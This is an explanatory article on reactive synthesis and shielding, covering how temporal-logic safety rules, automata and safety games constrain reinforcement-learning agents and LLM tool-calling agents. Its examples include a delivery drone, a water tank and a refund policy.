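# Reactive synthesis and game solving as ways to constrain learned agents

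## Background: learned policies, requirements and three ways to make a system obey

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a formal requirement. The controller must meet the requirement whatever its environment does, and if no such controller exists, the algorithm must report that. Computer scientists developed the idea for circuits, communication protocols and other systems that run indefinitely and exchange signals with their environment. Since 2017, some of them have also used it to constrain agents whose behaviour comes from training. The agent still chooses its own actions, but a separate component, called a shield, blocks those that could lead to a violation of the requirement.

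### Why a trained policy carries no guarantee

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone that observes which cell of a city map it occupies, flies north, and earns a reward when the package arrives. Over many attempts the agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. For all but simple tasks, the policy is usually a neural network.

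The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For learning, each transition also has a reward. If the drone chooses "north", it reaches the cell to the north with probability *p*. Otherwise, a south-west wind pushes it into the cell to the north-east, where there may be a building.

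Training tries to maximize the expected return, which is the average of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … over all possible runs. Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy can achieve the highest average and still include a step that sometimes runs the agent into a wall.

The obvious fix is to subtract reward for every crash, which makes crashes rarer but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the drone loses one point per step and 100 points per crash, and flying through a gap between two buildings saves eight steps but causes a crash 5% of the time. Flying through the gap then saves eight points and loses an average of five to crashes, so the best policy does it. If the penalty is raised to 1,000 points, the best policy avoids this gap but will still take one that saves as many steps with a 0.5% risk of crashing. Ignoring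 discounting and the lost delivery, the highest risk worth taking is the saving divided by the penalty, and no finite penalty brings that to zero.

Something similar happened in one of the survey's demonstrations, where wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell and the reward function penalised collisions. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. In a second demonstration, where another drone pursued it, the unshielded learner eventually learned to keep clear. Penalties can therefore work, but the learner had to collide many times first, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment learns what an action does by trying it.

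One approach is to have a component intercept every unsafe action before it takes effect and to penalize the learner for proposing it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that the final policy may still include unsafe actions under this arrangement. The component therefore has to stay in place after training ends.

### Requirements as sets of traces

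To guarantee something about a system, one must first state exactly what has to hold. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, state requirements in terms of traces. A trace is the sequence of observations and actions in one run of the system. For the drone, it is a cell, a move, the next cell, the next move, and so on. A requirement defines which traces are allowed, and a system meets the requirement if every trace it can produce is allowed.

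Requirements come in two basic kinds, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport first described in 1977. A safety property rules something out: the drone never hits a building. A liveness property demands that something happen: the drone eventually delivers the package. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the distinction the form it still has:

- *P* is a safety property if every infinite trace that violates *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue.
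- *P* is a liveness property if every finite trace, without exception, has some continuation that satisfies *P*.

A drone violates the safety requirement "never hits a building" as soon as it hits one, and nothing it does later can undo that, so an observer can detect the violation when it happens. An observer can never detect a violation of a liveness requirement such as "eventually delivers", because a drone that has circled the city for a year might still deliver tomorrow.

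A requirement that something eventually happens becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. For example, "the drone delivers within 30 minutes" is a safety property because it has been violated once 30 minutes pass without a delivery. Many everyday uses of "eventually" imply a deadline like this, and stating it lets an observer detect violations.

Many requirements are neither pure safety nor pure liveness properties. For example, "The drone stays over permitted streets until it has delivered" forbids leaving those streets before delivery and also demands delivery. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof starts with the smallest safety property that contains the requirement. This set may include "leftovers", which are traces that the requirement forbids. The set of all traces except the leftovers is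 a liveness property, because if some finite trace had only leftovers as continuations, removing them would give a smaller safety property that still contained the requirement. The intersection of the two sets is exactly the original requirement. Any requirement therefore has a safety part that a builder can split off and enforce, but that part may not include what people care about, since a drone that never takes off satisfies "never hits a building".

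### Verification, synthesis and enforcement

There are three ways to get a system to meet a requirement. Verification checks whether every trace of a finished system is allowed; model checking is the automated version. Synthesis constructs a system from the requirement, so that the system is correct by construction. Runtime enforcement leaves the system unchanged but corrects its behavior during the run by blocking, replacing or delaying actions.

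In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) compared the three approaches on a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The light must follow three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green passes from one to the other. A real controller may also coordinate with neighbouring lights, read car sensors and pedestrian buttons, and adjust to the time of day and the weather.

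Verifying the three rules means analysing all of that machinery, which may be too large. Synthesizing the controller requires a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the controller is to build. A shield needs only the three rules. It sits on the output wires and changes a signal when the signal would break a rule. It must also interfere as little as possible, because otherwise it could satisfy all three rules by showing red to everyone forever.

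Bloem and colleagues wanted a shield that works for any design with the right inputs and outputs, partly because engineers often buy circuit blocks from other companies and cannot see inside them. Such a shield is also useful for a neural policy, whose owner can read every weight but can seldom predict from them what the network will do in a state it has not met. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents. Their construction makes assumptions about the learner's inputs and outputs but almost none about what happens in between, so the guarantee holds both during and after training, however slowly the learner converges.

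The guarantee now depends on a model of the environment, though. If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it, and a shield that keeps a car out of every state labelled "collision" cannot make the car's vision system recognise a pedestrian. Relying on the model instead of the network makes sense if the model is easier to get right. That is fairly clear for a drone on a map, but much less clear for an agent that browses the web.

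Enforcement of this kind also requires acting before a violation happens. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. A runtime monitor, a program that reads the trace and reports violations, would do so only after the car had gone over the edge. An enforcer has to brake at the last point from which the car can still stop. Finding that point requires reasoning about everything the environment might do next, which synthesis algorithms do.

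### From Church's problem to shields

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the original synthesis problem, which is to construct a circuit that turns an endless stream of inputs into outputs that meet a given requirement, or determine that no such circuit exists. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* illustrates the problem with an arbiter, a circuit that shares one communication bus between two clients. Every request must eventually receive a grant, and the two clients must never hold a grant at the same time. One correct solution ignores the requests and grants the bus to each client in turn, and anyone who writes requirements for a machine should expect solutions like this.

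Büchi and Landweber answered the question in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies* (1967), a technical report usually cited in its 1969 journal version. They treated the problem as a game in which one player picks the inputs, the other answers with outputs, and the second player wins if the two infinite sequences together satisfy the requirement. They proved that one of the two players always has a winning strategy, that a machine with finite memory can carry it out, and that an algorithm can find it. This settled the question in principle, but for the logic they used, no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time.

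Pnueli (1977) introduced a more usable language in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. The classical theory of program correctness dealt with programs that compute a result and stop. Pnueli was concerned with operating systems, which normally keep running, and he reduced their correctness to two notions, invariance (something holds throughout) and eventuality (whenever one thing happens, another follows). Linear temporal logic (LTL), with operators such as "always" and "eventually", grew out of this work and became the common language of verification and synthesis.

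Control engineers worked on a related problem. In 1987 Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, described a plant as a generator of event sequences, some legal and some not, and looked for a supervisor that keeps the plant within the legal ones. The supervisor can disable some events, but others, such as a machine breaking down, are uncontrollable. Ramadge and Wonham reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable set of sequences inside the legal set. Choosing the largest set is similar to the later requirement that a shield forbid only what it must, and the survey article on shields places shielding within this framework.

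Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, combined Church's problem with temporal logic. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, recount that two earlier attempts had checked only whether some trace satisfies the requirement, overlooking that the environment may be hostile. For example, some traces satisfy the requirement "the porch light comes on exactly one second before a visitor rings", but no controller can guarantee it. The controller would have to foresee the ring, which Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, called clairvoyance. A requirement is realizable if some controller can guarantee it. Deciding whether an LTL requirement is realizable takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, and this result discouraged many practitioners from trying synthesis. Researchers founded an annual tool competition in 2014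 partly to change their minds, but Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*, reported that industry had still not adopted synthesis, although it had long used model checking.

Work on enforcement began separately, in computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied what a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program run and stop it before a violation. Firewalls and operating-system kernels work this way, and a typical policy forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Schneider, who had co-written the 1985 paper on liveness, proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. The mechanism has to decide from the finite trace so far. If it stopped a program for not yet doing something good, it would also stop programs that were about to do it.

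However, a circuit such as a traffic light controller cannot simply stop, because it must produce an output at every instant without waiting to see what comes next. The 2015 shields of Bloem and colleagues therefore replace a wrong output immediately. Bloem and colleagues computed them by solving safety games, in which one player wins by keeping the play out of unsafe states forever. These shields needed no model of the traffic, since the three rules concern only the controller's own signals. In other systems, safety also depends on the environment, as when wind affects whether a drone crashes. Alshiekh and colleagues added a model of the environment when they brought shields to reinforcement learning, in an August 2017 preprint that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018.

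### What a builder has to do

In their method, the builder first writes the safety requirement in temporal logic and translates it into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace and enters an error state when a violation occurs. The builder then makes an abstraction of the environment, a simplified finite model that must allow everything the real environment can do. The builder combines the two into a safety game and computes its winning region, the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. The resulting shield goes into the learning loop either before the agent, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces forbidden ones.

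Few real environments fit this method without changes. If the environment involves chance, continuous motion or hidden information, the builder often has to accept a bound on the risk or a more cautious shield. If there are too many states, the computation won't finish, and the remaining options are to verify the network itself or train it differently. For a language-model agent, the actions are tool calls, and the abstraction has to cover whatever the tools may return.

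## Writing a requirement that can be enforced at runtime

A shield needs a requirement that a program can check, so the builder must first turn an English sentence into a formula. For example, a customer-service agent that pays refunds by calling a tool might have the rule "no refund before an approval". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) enforces rules of this kind on language-model agents.

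Suppose a run proceeds in steps. In each step, the environment moves first and may deliver an approval, and then the agent acts and may pay a refund. An atomic proposition is a statement that is either true or false at each step. Here, *approve* is true when the environment delivers an approval in that step, and *refund* is true when the agent pays a refund in that step.

### From a sentence to a formula

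LTL combines atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and operators that refer to later steps. At step *i* of a trace:

- X *a* ("next") is true if *a* is true at step *i* + 1.
- F *a* ("eventually") is true if *a* is true at step *i* or some later step.
- G *a* ("always") is true if *a* is true at step *i* and every later step.
- *a* U *b* ("until") is true if *b* is true at step *i* or some later step, and *a* is true at every step from *i* until then.

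A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step.

The until operator requires *b* to happen, which is too strong for the refund rule. The formula ¬*refund* U *approve* would be false for a run in which a customer only asks about opening hours and nobody approves anything. The weak until, W, drops this requirement, since *a* W *b* means (*a* U *b*) ∨ G *a*. The rule is therefore ¬*refund* W *approve*.

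Writing the formula also exposes an ambiguity in the English sentence about whether each refund needs its own approval. This formula allows every later refund after a single approval. If each refund needs its own, the formula becomes (¬*refund* W *approve*) ∧ G(*refund* → X(¬*refund* W *approve*)).

Customer-service sessions and most training episodes end. LTLf has the same syntax as LTL but applies to finite traces, which changes the meaning of some formulas. X *a* is always false at the last step because there is no next step (*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, 2026). The formula for separate approvals would therefore reject any session that ends with a refund, even an approved one. The "weak next" operator fixes this because it is true at the last step. G F *a* means that *a* happens infinitely often on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it means only that *a* is true at the last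 step (*Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP*, 2024).

### The automaton and its verdicts

An algorithm can translate any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton, in which the current state and the events of a step determine the next state. For ¬*refund* W *approve*, three states are enough:

- **Waiting** is the initial state. The automaton stays there while neither an approval nor a refund occurs. An approval takes it to Approved, and a refund without an approval takes it to Violated.
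- **Approved** is permanent, whatever happens next.
- **Violated** is permanent too.

A safety automaton signals a violation by entering an error state it can never leave. Suppose the agent looks up an order, receives an approval and pays a refund. After these three steps, the automaton is in the states Waiting, Approved and Approved, respectively. If the agent pays the refund before receiving the approval, the states are Waiting, Violated and Violated, because a later approval doesn't undo the violation.

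Researchers in runtime verification, the study of programs that check running systems, distinguish four verdicts on an unfinished trace. The trace *permanently* satisfies or violates a formula if every continuation gives the same result. It *currently* satisfies or violates the formula if stopping now would give that result but some continuation would change it. The following table applies the verdicts to a short session and three formulas, the last of which requires a confirmation after every refund.

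| Step | Event | ¬*refund* W *approve* | ¬*refund* U *approve* | G(*refund* → F *confirm*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order lookup | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| 2 | approval | permanently satisfied | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| 3 | refund | permanently satisfied | permanently satisfied | currently violated |
| 4 | confirmation | permanently satisfied | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |

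The confirmation formula never gets a permanent verdict, because a later confirmation can always satisfy it and a later refund can always violate it again. The system of Xiao and colleagues checks each tool call before it runs and blocks it only if it would cause a permanent violation, so it never blocks a call because of this formula. It can only remind the agent of the missing confirmation at the end of the session and record a failure if none follows.

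A monitor can avoid building the whole automaton by storing only what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy, as Xiao and colleagues do. For the refund rule, this remainder is the original formula after an uneventful step, "true" after an approval and "false" after an unapproved refund. The work per step does not grow with the length of the trace. However, a remainder can become impossible to satisfy before the program simplifies it to "false", so the monitor may report a violation late.

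### Which requirements an enforcer can enforce

Schneider proved that an enforcer that can only halt runs can enforce only safety properties, because if it halts one run, it halts every run that begins the same way. To enforce a safety property, the enforcer uses the safety automaton to halt the run just before a step that leads to the error state.

This assumes that the enforcer can prevent every relevant event. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe. "A manager answers every request within a day" is a safety property, but an enforcer attached to the agent cannot enforce it, because it cannot stop time from passing or make the manager answer.

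Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved that edit automata, which can suppress or insert actions as well as halt the program, enforce strictly more than safety properties. For the earlier rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every refund, an edit automaton can hold back the refund until the program sends the confirmation, then release both in order. If the program never sends one, the refund never reaches the bank, so the released actions still satisfy the rule. *What Can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (2012), by Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, likewise proposes storing actions and releasing them once the run has proved safe.

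Holding an action back works only if the program can continue without that action's effect. An agent that needs a refund's transaction number to write the confirmation would wait forever if the refund were held back. Bloem and colleagues rejected both approaches for circuits, which cannot wait. A robot that has to steer immediately has much the same problem.

### Why a monitor is not enough

Suppose the company adds a second rule, G(*promise* → X *refund*), which requires the agent to pay a refund in the step after it promises one. No approval has arrived yet, and the agent is about to promise a refund.

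A monitor doesn't flag the promise, because both rules can still be satisfied if the approval arrives at the start of the next step and the agent pays. But the agent doesn't control approvals. If none arrives, it must either pay without approval or break its promise, and both are violations. So the promise was a mistake, even though it broke no rule when the agent made it.

A monitor checks whether *some* sequence of future events satisfies the requirement, including events that only the environment can bring about. Game solving checks whether the agent has a strategy that satisfies the requirement for *every* sequence of environment moves. Here, it shows that the agent may promise a refund only after an approval, even though nobody wrote that rule down.

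A gate that waits for a permanent violation would let the promise through. If no approval came, the first rule would then make it reject the refund and the second would make it reject every other tool call, leaving the agent with nothing it could do. Bloem and colleagues give a circuit example with the same structure. From one state of their automaton, the next input alone decides whether the error state follows. The shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it has to keep the circuit from entering the earlier state.

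### The 2015 shields for circuits

The shields of Bloem and colleagues must enforce the requirement whatever the circuit does, and must interfere as little as possible. That is, a shield must leave the circuit's output unchanged until a violation becomes unavoidable for some future inputs, and return control soon afterwards. A "*k*-stabilizing" shield may change outputs for at most *k* consecutive steps after a mistake. The algorithm first looks for a shield with *k* = 1 and raises *k* if none exists.

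Recovery is the hard part, because after a correction the state tracked by the shield may no longer match the circuit's state. In one test, the farm road had green and a bug made the controller give green directly to the highway, without first giving both roads red. The shield replaced this output with red for both. A correct controller could have done the same or kept the farm road green, so the shield tracked both possibilities. In the next step the controller again gave green to the highway. This was legal if both lights had just been red, so the shield let it pass and dropped the other possibility. If the shield had kept the farm road green in its first correction, it would have needed a second one.

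If the circuit makes another mistake during recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the requirement but no longer limits its changes. According to *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019), Wu and colleagues criticised this design as unable to handle bursts of errors and proposed shields that instead minimise the deviation at each step. Bloem and colleagues had already sketched a variant that restarts the recovery period after each mistake. Their main design assumes that mistakes are rare, which is reasonable for a nearly finished circuit but not for a learner that starts by acting at random.

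For some requirements, no *k* is large enough. Suppose a device must stay in one of two modes forever, and its first output fits neither. The shield has to pick a mode. If the device then settles into the other one, the shield must correct every later output, even though the device made only one mistake.

The prototype produced the traffic-light shield in a fraction of a second. It was also tested on nine sets of rules for a bus arbiter. Six took between 0.1 and 242 seconds, and the other three did not finish within an hour. Bloem and colleagues considered this acceptable because the critical rules of a real system are usually few and simple.

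### How requirements go wrong

A shield enforces the formula it was built from, even if the person who wrote it meant something else. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) measured how often people write the wrong formula. They asked students in a logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, to translate short English sentences about coloured lights into LTL. The researchers got 28% of the formulas wrong. Students got 47% wrong, both in a written survey and in a later round where they explained their reasoning aloud. When translating formulas into English, researchers got 15% wrong and students just under a quarter.

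The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always" (G). For the refund agent, *refund* → X *confirm* applies only to the first step of the session, so a shield built from it would ignore every later refund. The formula needs a G in front to require a confirmation in the step after every refund. Many participants also read U as W, including nine of the eleven students who explained their reasoning aloud. A reviewer who made this mistake would accept ¬*refund* U *approve* without noticing that it requires an approval in every session.

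Even people who know finite-trace logics write wrong formulas. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed people around a 2023 research symposium on such logics, and about a third of the formulas they wrote were wrong. Asked to express "red is on exactly once", several wrote F(*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*). This requires red to come on and then stay off, but it allows any number of earlier reds. The same formula for "exactly one refund" would permit five refunds, as long as the agent then stopped.

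These participants had little time and no tools to check their answers, so a careful engineer may do better. But the sentences were far simpler than a real refund policy. Examples help catch such errors. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that responds to a wrong formula with a trace showing why it is wrong. Its users answered 23% of 2,261 questions incorrectly, most often because of the missing "always". Before constructing a shield, a builder can likewise generate a few traces that the formula allows and check whether they look acceptable.

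An agent can satisfy a correct formula just because the rule never applies. For example, an agent that never pays refunds satisfies G(*refund* → F *confirm*). *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* discusses this problem, known as vacuous satisfaction. A report that an agent obeyed a rule in every test means little unless it also states how often the rule applied.

### When no shield exists

Rules that make sense separately may be impossible to satisfy together. In the simplest case, no trace satisfies them all. Deciding whether any finite trace satisfies an LTLf formula is PSPACE-complete, according to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026). It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the formula's length. Xiao and colleagues run such a check on their whole rule library and list the smallest sets that conflict.

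That check misses conflicts that depend on the environment. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, give an example with two whole numbers, *x* chosen by the environment and *y* by the agent. At every step, two rules apply:

- If *x* < 2, then *y* must be greater than 1 in the next step.
- If *x* ≥ 2, then *y* must be less than *x* in the same step.

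Many traces satisfy both rules, such as those where *x* is always 5 and *y* is always 3. But the environment can choose *x* = 1 and then *x* = 2. In the second step *y* must be greater than 1 and less than 2, which no whole number is. The requirement is unrealizable, so no shield can enforce it.

When a requirement is unrealizable, a synthesis tool can report this and produce a strategy by which the environment wins, but the strategy may be an automaton too large to understand. Rodríguez and colleagues look for a short explanation instead. They make *k* copies of the variables, one per step, and ask a solver whether environment moves *x*₀, …, *x*ₖ₋₁ exist such that every choice of *y*₀, …, *y*ₖ₋₁ breaks a rule. If no such moves exist, they increase *k*. For the example above, the solver finds the environment moves 1, 2.

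The same approach would explain a conflict between "no refund before an approval" and "pay every requested refund within three steps" by giving a case in which a customer asks for a refund and the manager doesn't respond for three steps.

Sometimes the environment can win only by reacting to the agent, so no fixed sequence of moves works. Rodríguez and colleagues also search for conditional explanations, in which each environment move may depend on the agent's earlier moves. For an unrealizable safety requirement, this search succeeds if *k* is large enough, but it is much slower. On modified industrial examples, their faster method for finding a fixed sequence took 8 to 14 seconds to search 100 steps, after a few seconds of preparation. Searching only ten steps for a conditional explanation took from about six minutes to an hour and a half.

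The paper illustrates such explanations with a drone that has to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. A fixed sequence of gusts that always causes a crash shows that the specification allows wind too strong for any controller. A conditional explanation, in which the wind pushes the drone one way and then reverses as it recovers, shows that the specification allows the wind to change direction unrealistically fast. In either case the designer can make the requirement realizable by assuming limits on the wind, but the shield then protects the drone only in wind that stays within those limits.

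## Modelling the environment the agent acts in

Promising a refund before it is approved is a mistake only because the approval may never arrive. An algorithm can forbid an action because of its consequences only if someone has modelled what those consequences can be. The traffic-light shield did not need such a model, but most agents act on something outside themselves.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to use as little heating energy as possible. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The tank must never run dry or fill up completely, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

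Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks none of these rules immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds. In that time six litres could flow in and none out, which would fill the tank. From 93 litres the level can reach only 99, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, since the tank could lose three litres before the valve may open again. Neither limit is written in the requirement, but both follow from combining it with the flow rates.

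### What the model must include

The model can leave out a great deal. The tank's energy use depends on the water level in a way that the agent has to learn, but it has no effect on whether the tank overflows. Alshiekh and colleagues define the abstraction in two parts:

- An observer function *f* gives every state *s* of the real MDP a label *f*(*s*). For the tank, the label could be the water level in whole litres.
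- A safety automaton reads the labels and actions of a run. On the run *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …, it starts in state *q*₀ and moves to *q*ᵢ₊₁ = δ(*q*ᵢ, (*f*(*s*ᵢ), *a*ᵢ)), where δ is its transition function.

The automaton is an abstraction of the MDP if no run of the MDP takes the automaton into its error state. Reaching this state means that something has happened that the model rules out, whereas reaching the error state of the requirement's automaton means that the requirement has been violated.

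This soundness condition requires the automaton to accept everything the real environment can do, but allows it to accept more. Suppose a pressure surge can push three litres into the tank in one second, and the builder left this transition out of the automaton. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres, which the shield permits. The surge takes the level to 96, and two ordinary seconds take it to 98 and then 100, so the missing transition has caused a violation even though the algorithm made no mistake.

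Overestimating the maximum inflow reduces performance rather than safety. If the builder assumes 5 litres per second when the true maximum is 2, the shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 84 litres, so part of the tank goes unused. A model in which anything can happen is always sound, but it allows the tank to fill up from any level in one step, so no shield exists.

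The labels must also be correct. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that computes shields and connects them to standard learning tools. The user still has to supply a model and a function that maps each of the agent's observations to a state of the model. If that function returns 90 litres when the tank holds 95, the shield will apply the wrong rule. Pranger and Könighofer generate models automatically for a collection of small grid worlds, whose rules already exist as code. They write that building a model for other environments can take considerable effort, and they describe it as the main remaining requirement.

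### Turning a Markov decision process into a game

An abstraction of this kind lists possible outcomes without probabilities. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* derives one from the delivery drone's MDP by deleting the probabilities and treating the environment as an opponent that chooses the outcome of each move. This turns the MDP into a game. If the agent picks "north" in cell 4A, the environment picks either 4B, the cell to the north, or 5B, where the wind pushes the drone into a building.

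In this game the drone should never enter 4A, because flying north from there can end in 5B and flying east ends in a building with or without drift. The shield must therefore also forbid moves that could end in 4A. Working backwards in the same way identifies more dangerous cells, including some from which the wind takes three steps to force a crash.

The builder no longer has to know how likely each drift is, which helps when there is too little data to estimate it. The guarantee also covers wind whose strength changes from day to day, as long as the model lists every drift it produces. The same method works for other agents, as in the demonstration with a pursuing drone, where the model treats the pursuer as the opponent. The shielded learner never crashed and learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time the unshielded learner needed.

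Treating the environment as an opponent makes the agent cautious, because a one-in-a-billion gust counts as much as a daily one. In the demonstration with a 5% chance of drift, a shield that tolerated no risk sent the drone around a building. Shields that tolerated a small risk let it fly between the buildings, and it earned more reward. Some models leave the agent no safe action at all, for example when a sensor can fail at any step and the opponent can therefore make it fail at every step.

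### When the environment departs from the model

Each state of the safety game combines a state of the requirement's automaton with a state of the abstraction. The agent loses if the requirement's automaton reaches its error state first, and wins permanently if the abstraction does, an outcome Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state". Without this rule, the opponent could win by making the water level jump from 50 to 100 litres, which doesn't happen in a real tank.

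If a surge that the model excludes occurs during a real run, however, the rule puts the game in the paradise state, where the agent cannot lose. The shield then permits every action from then on, including opening the valve at 99 litres. It gives no warning unless the builder has added one, although its internal state shows what has happened.

A shield can also look up the agent's current state in a table of risks, as Pranger and Könighofer's library does. If the wind carries the drone to an unexpected cell, the shield uses the entry for that cell. If every action there is too risky, it permits the least risky ones. This is more sensible than permitting everything, but the table still comes from the model that was wrong about the wind.

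Checking the model during a run can reveal how poorly it fits. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a shield for a simulated car, built with a theorem prover for physical systems. The shield was supposed to act only while a second monitor confirmed that the car's behaviour matched the verified model. The simulator differed from the model so much that this condition would have switched the shield off in most states. The researchers then relaxed the monitor to check only whether the car was in a region covered by the proof. This kept the shield active but removed most of the evidence that the proof applied to the car.

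In a random environment, a single surprising step is only weak evidence that a learned safety certificate no longer fits the observed behaviour. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor that accumulates this evidence over many steps. It limits the probability of a false alarm however long it runs within an episode. Because an alarm alone doesn't make the agent safe, the system also needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out.

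Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, change the specification when one of its assumptions fails. In one test, an agent controls a mine pump that must run after high water and be off after methane appears, since running it then could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two rules conflict and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

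Their system detects this, pauses the agent and weakens the assumption until it fits what has been observed. If no controller can then meet the rules, the system weakens the rules too. It then computes a new shield. For the mine, it changed the first rule to require pumping only when there is no methane. In the changed environment, agents with a fixed shield for both original rules had a success rate of 0%, while agents with the repaired shield had 100%. But success here means obeying the repaired rules, which allow the water to stay high for as long as the methane remains. Pausing the agent is also harmless only if the environment stops too, as a simulation does.

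### Learning the model from runs

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) start without a model and infer one while the agent learns. Their algorithm stores recorded runs as a tree, in which runs share a branch until they diverge. It then merges points whose recorded continuations do not contradict each other. This produces an automaton, from which the algorithm regularly computes a new shield.

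Merging lets the shield generalise. If turning left led to a crash at one point, the shield also forbids it at every point merged with that one, even if the agent has never tried it there. With little data, however, the runs from two very different points may not yet contradict each other, so the points could be merged by mistake. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if the runs from both share a long enough sequence of events.

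The shield treats actions with no recorded outcome as safe, because forbidding them would stop the agent from exploring. As a result, it cannot prevent a mistake unless the agent has already made a similar one. The method also assumes that the agent's action and the environment's observable move jointly determine what happens next.

The usual guarantee applies once the learned automaton is a true abstraction of the environment. Waga and colleagues show that this happens in the limit if the learner eventually tries every permitted action and episodes are long enough to reach every state. Before then, the shield only makes violations rarer. In all seven of their test tasks, it led to fewer training episodes with undesired behaviour than either unshielded learning or an earlier shielding method, though it added up to about two and a half hours of computing time. In a car-racing game, the reduction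 was about 77% compared with unshielded learning. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the average number of such episodes fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. That many may be acceptable in a simulator, but hardly for a physical robot that can break in a crash.

### Allowing for errors in the probabilities

A builder with a simulator can estimate the transition probabilities by trying every action many times in every state, but a shield computed from these estimates inherits their errors. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) therefore replace each estimate with an interval, chosen so that all the intervals contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence. An opponent then picks the worst probabilities within the intervals. It can make wind drift somewhat more likely than the samples suggest, but it cannot raise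 a 5% chance of drift to a certainty.

Sampling alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. If the drone never drifts west in 10,000 attempts, a 95% interval for the probability of that transition still extends to about 0.04%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore also need to assume either that the builder knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. If the minimum is 1%, the builder can rule out any unseen transition once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed ones add up to more than 99%.

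Under these assumptions, they prove with the same 95% confidence that every policy the shield permits keeps the probability of a violation in the real environment below the chosen limit. They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pacman game, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout, whereas shields based on simple estimates often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields earned less reward at small sample sizes, and in one Pacman version the smallest samples were not enough to build one.

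Each safety measurement came from only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the case for the method rests mainly on the proof. The proof applies to the environment that produced the samples, so if that was a simulator, the intervals do not account for differences between the simulator and the real world.

### Filling in a proof at runtime

Engineers often know the equations that govern a system but not all the numbers in them. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an expert proves safety in advance for any values within certain bounds. The agent's measurements then tighten the bounds during the run.

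One of their examples is a train that must stop before position *e*. It is at position *x* with speed *v*, can accelerate at rate *A* and brake at rate *B*, and makes a new decision at least every *T* seconds. The shield permits acceleration only if the train could still stop in time afterwards:

*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*

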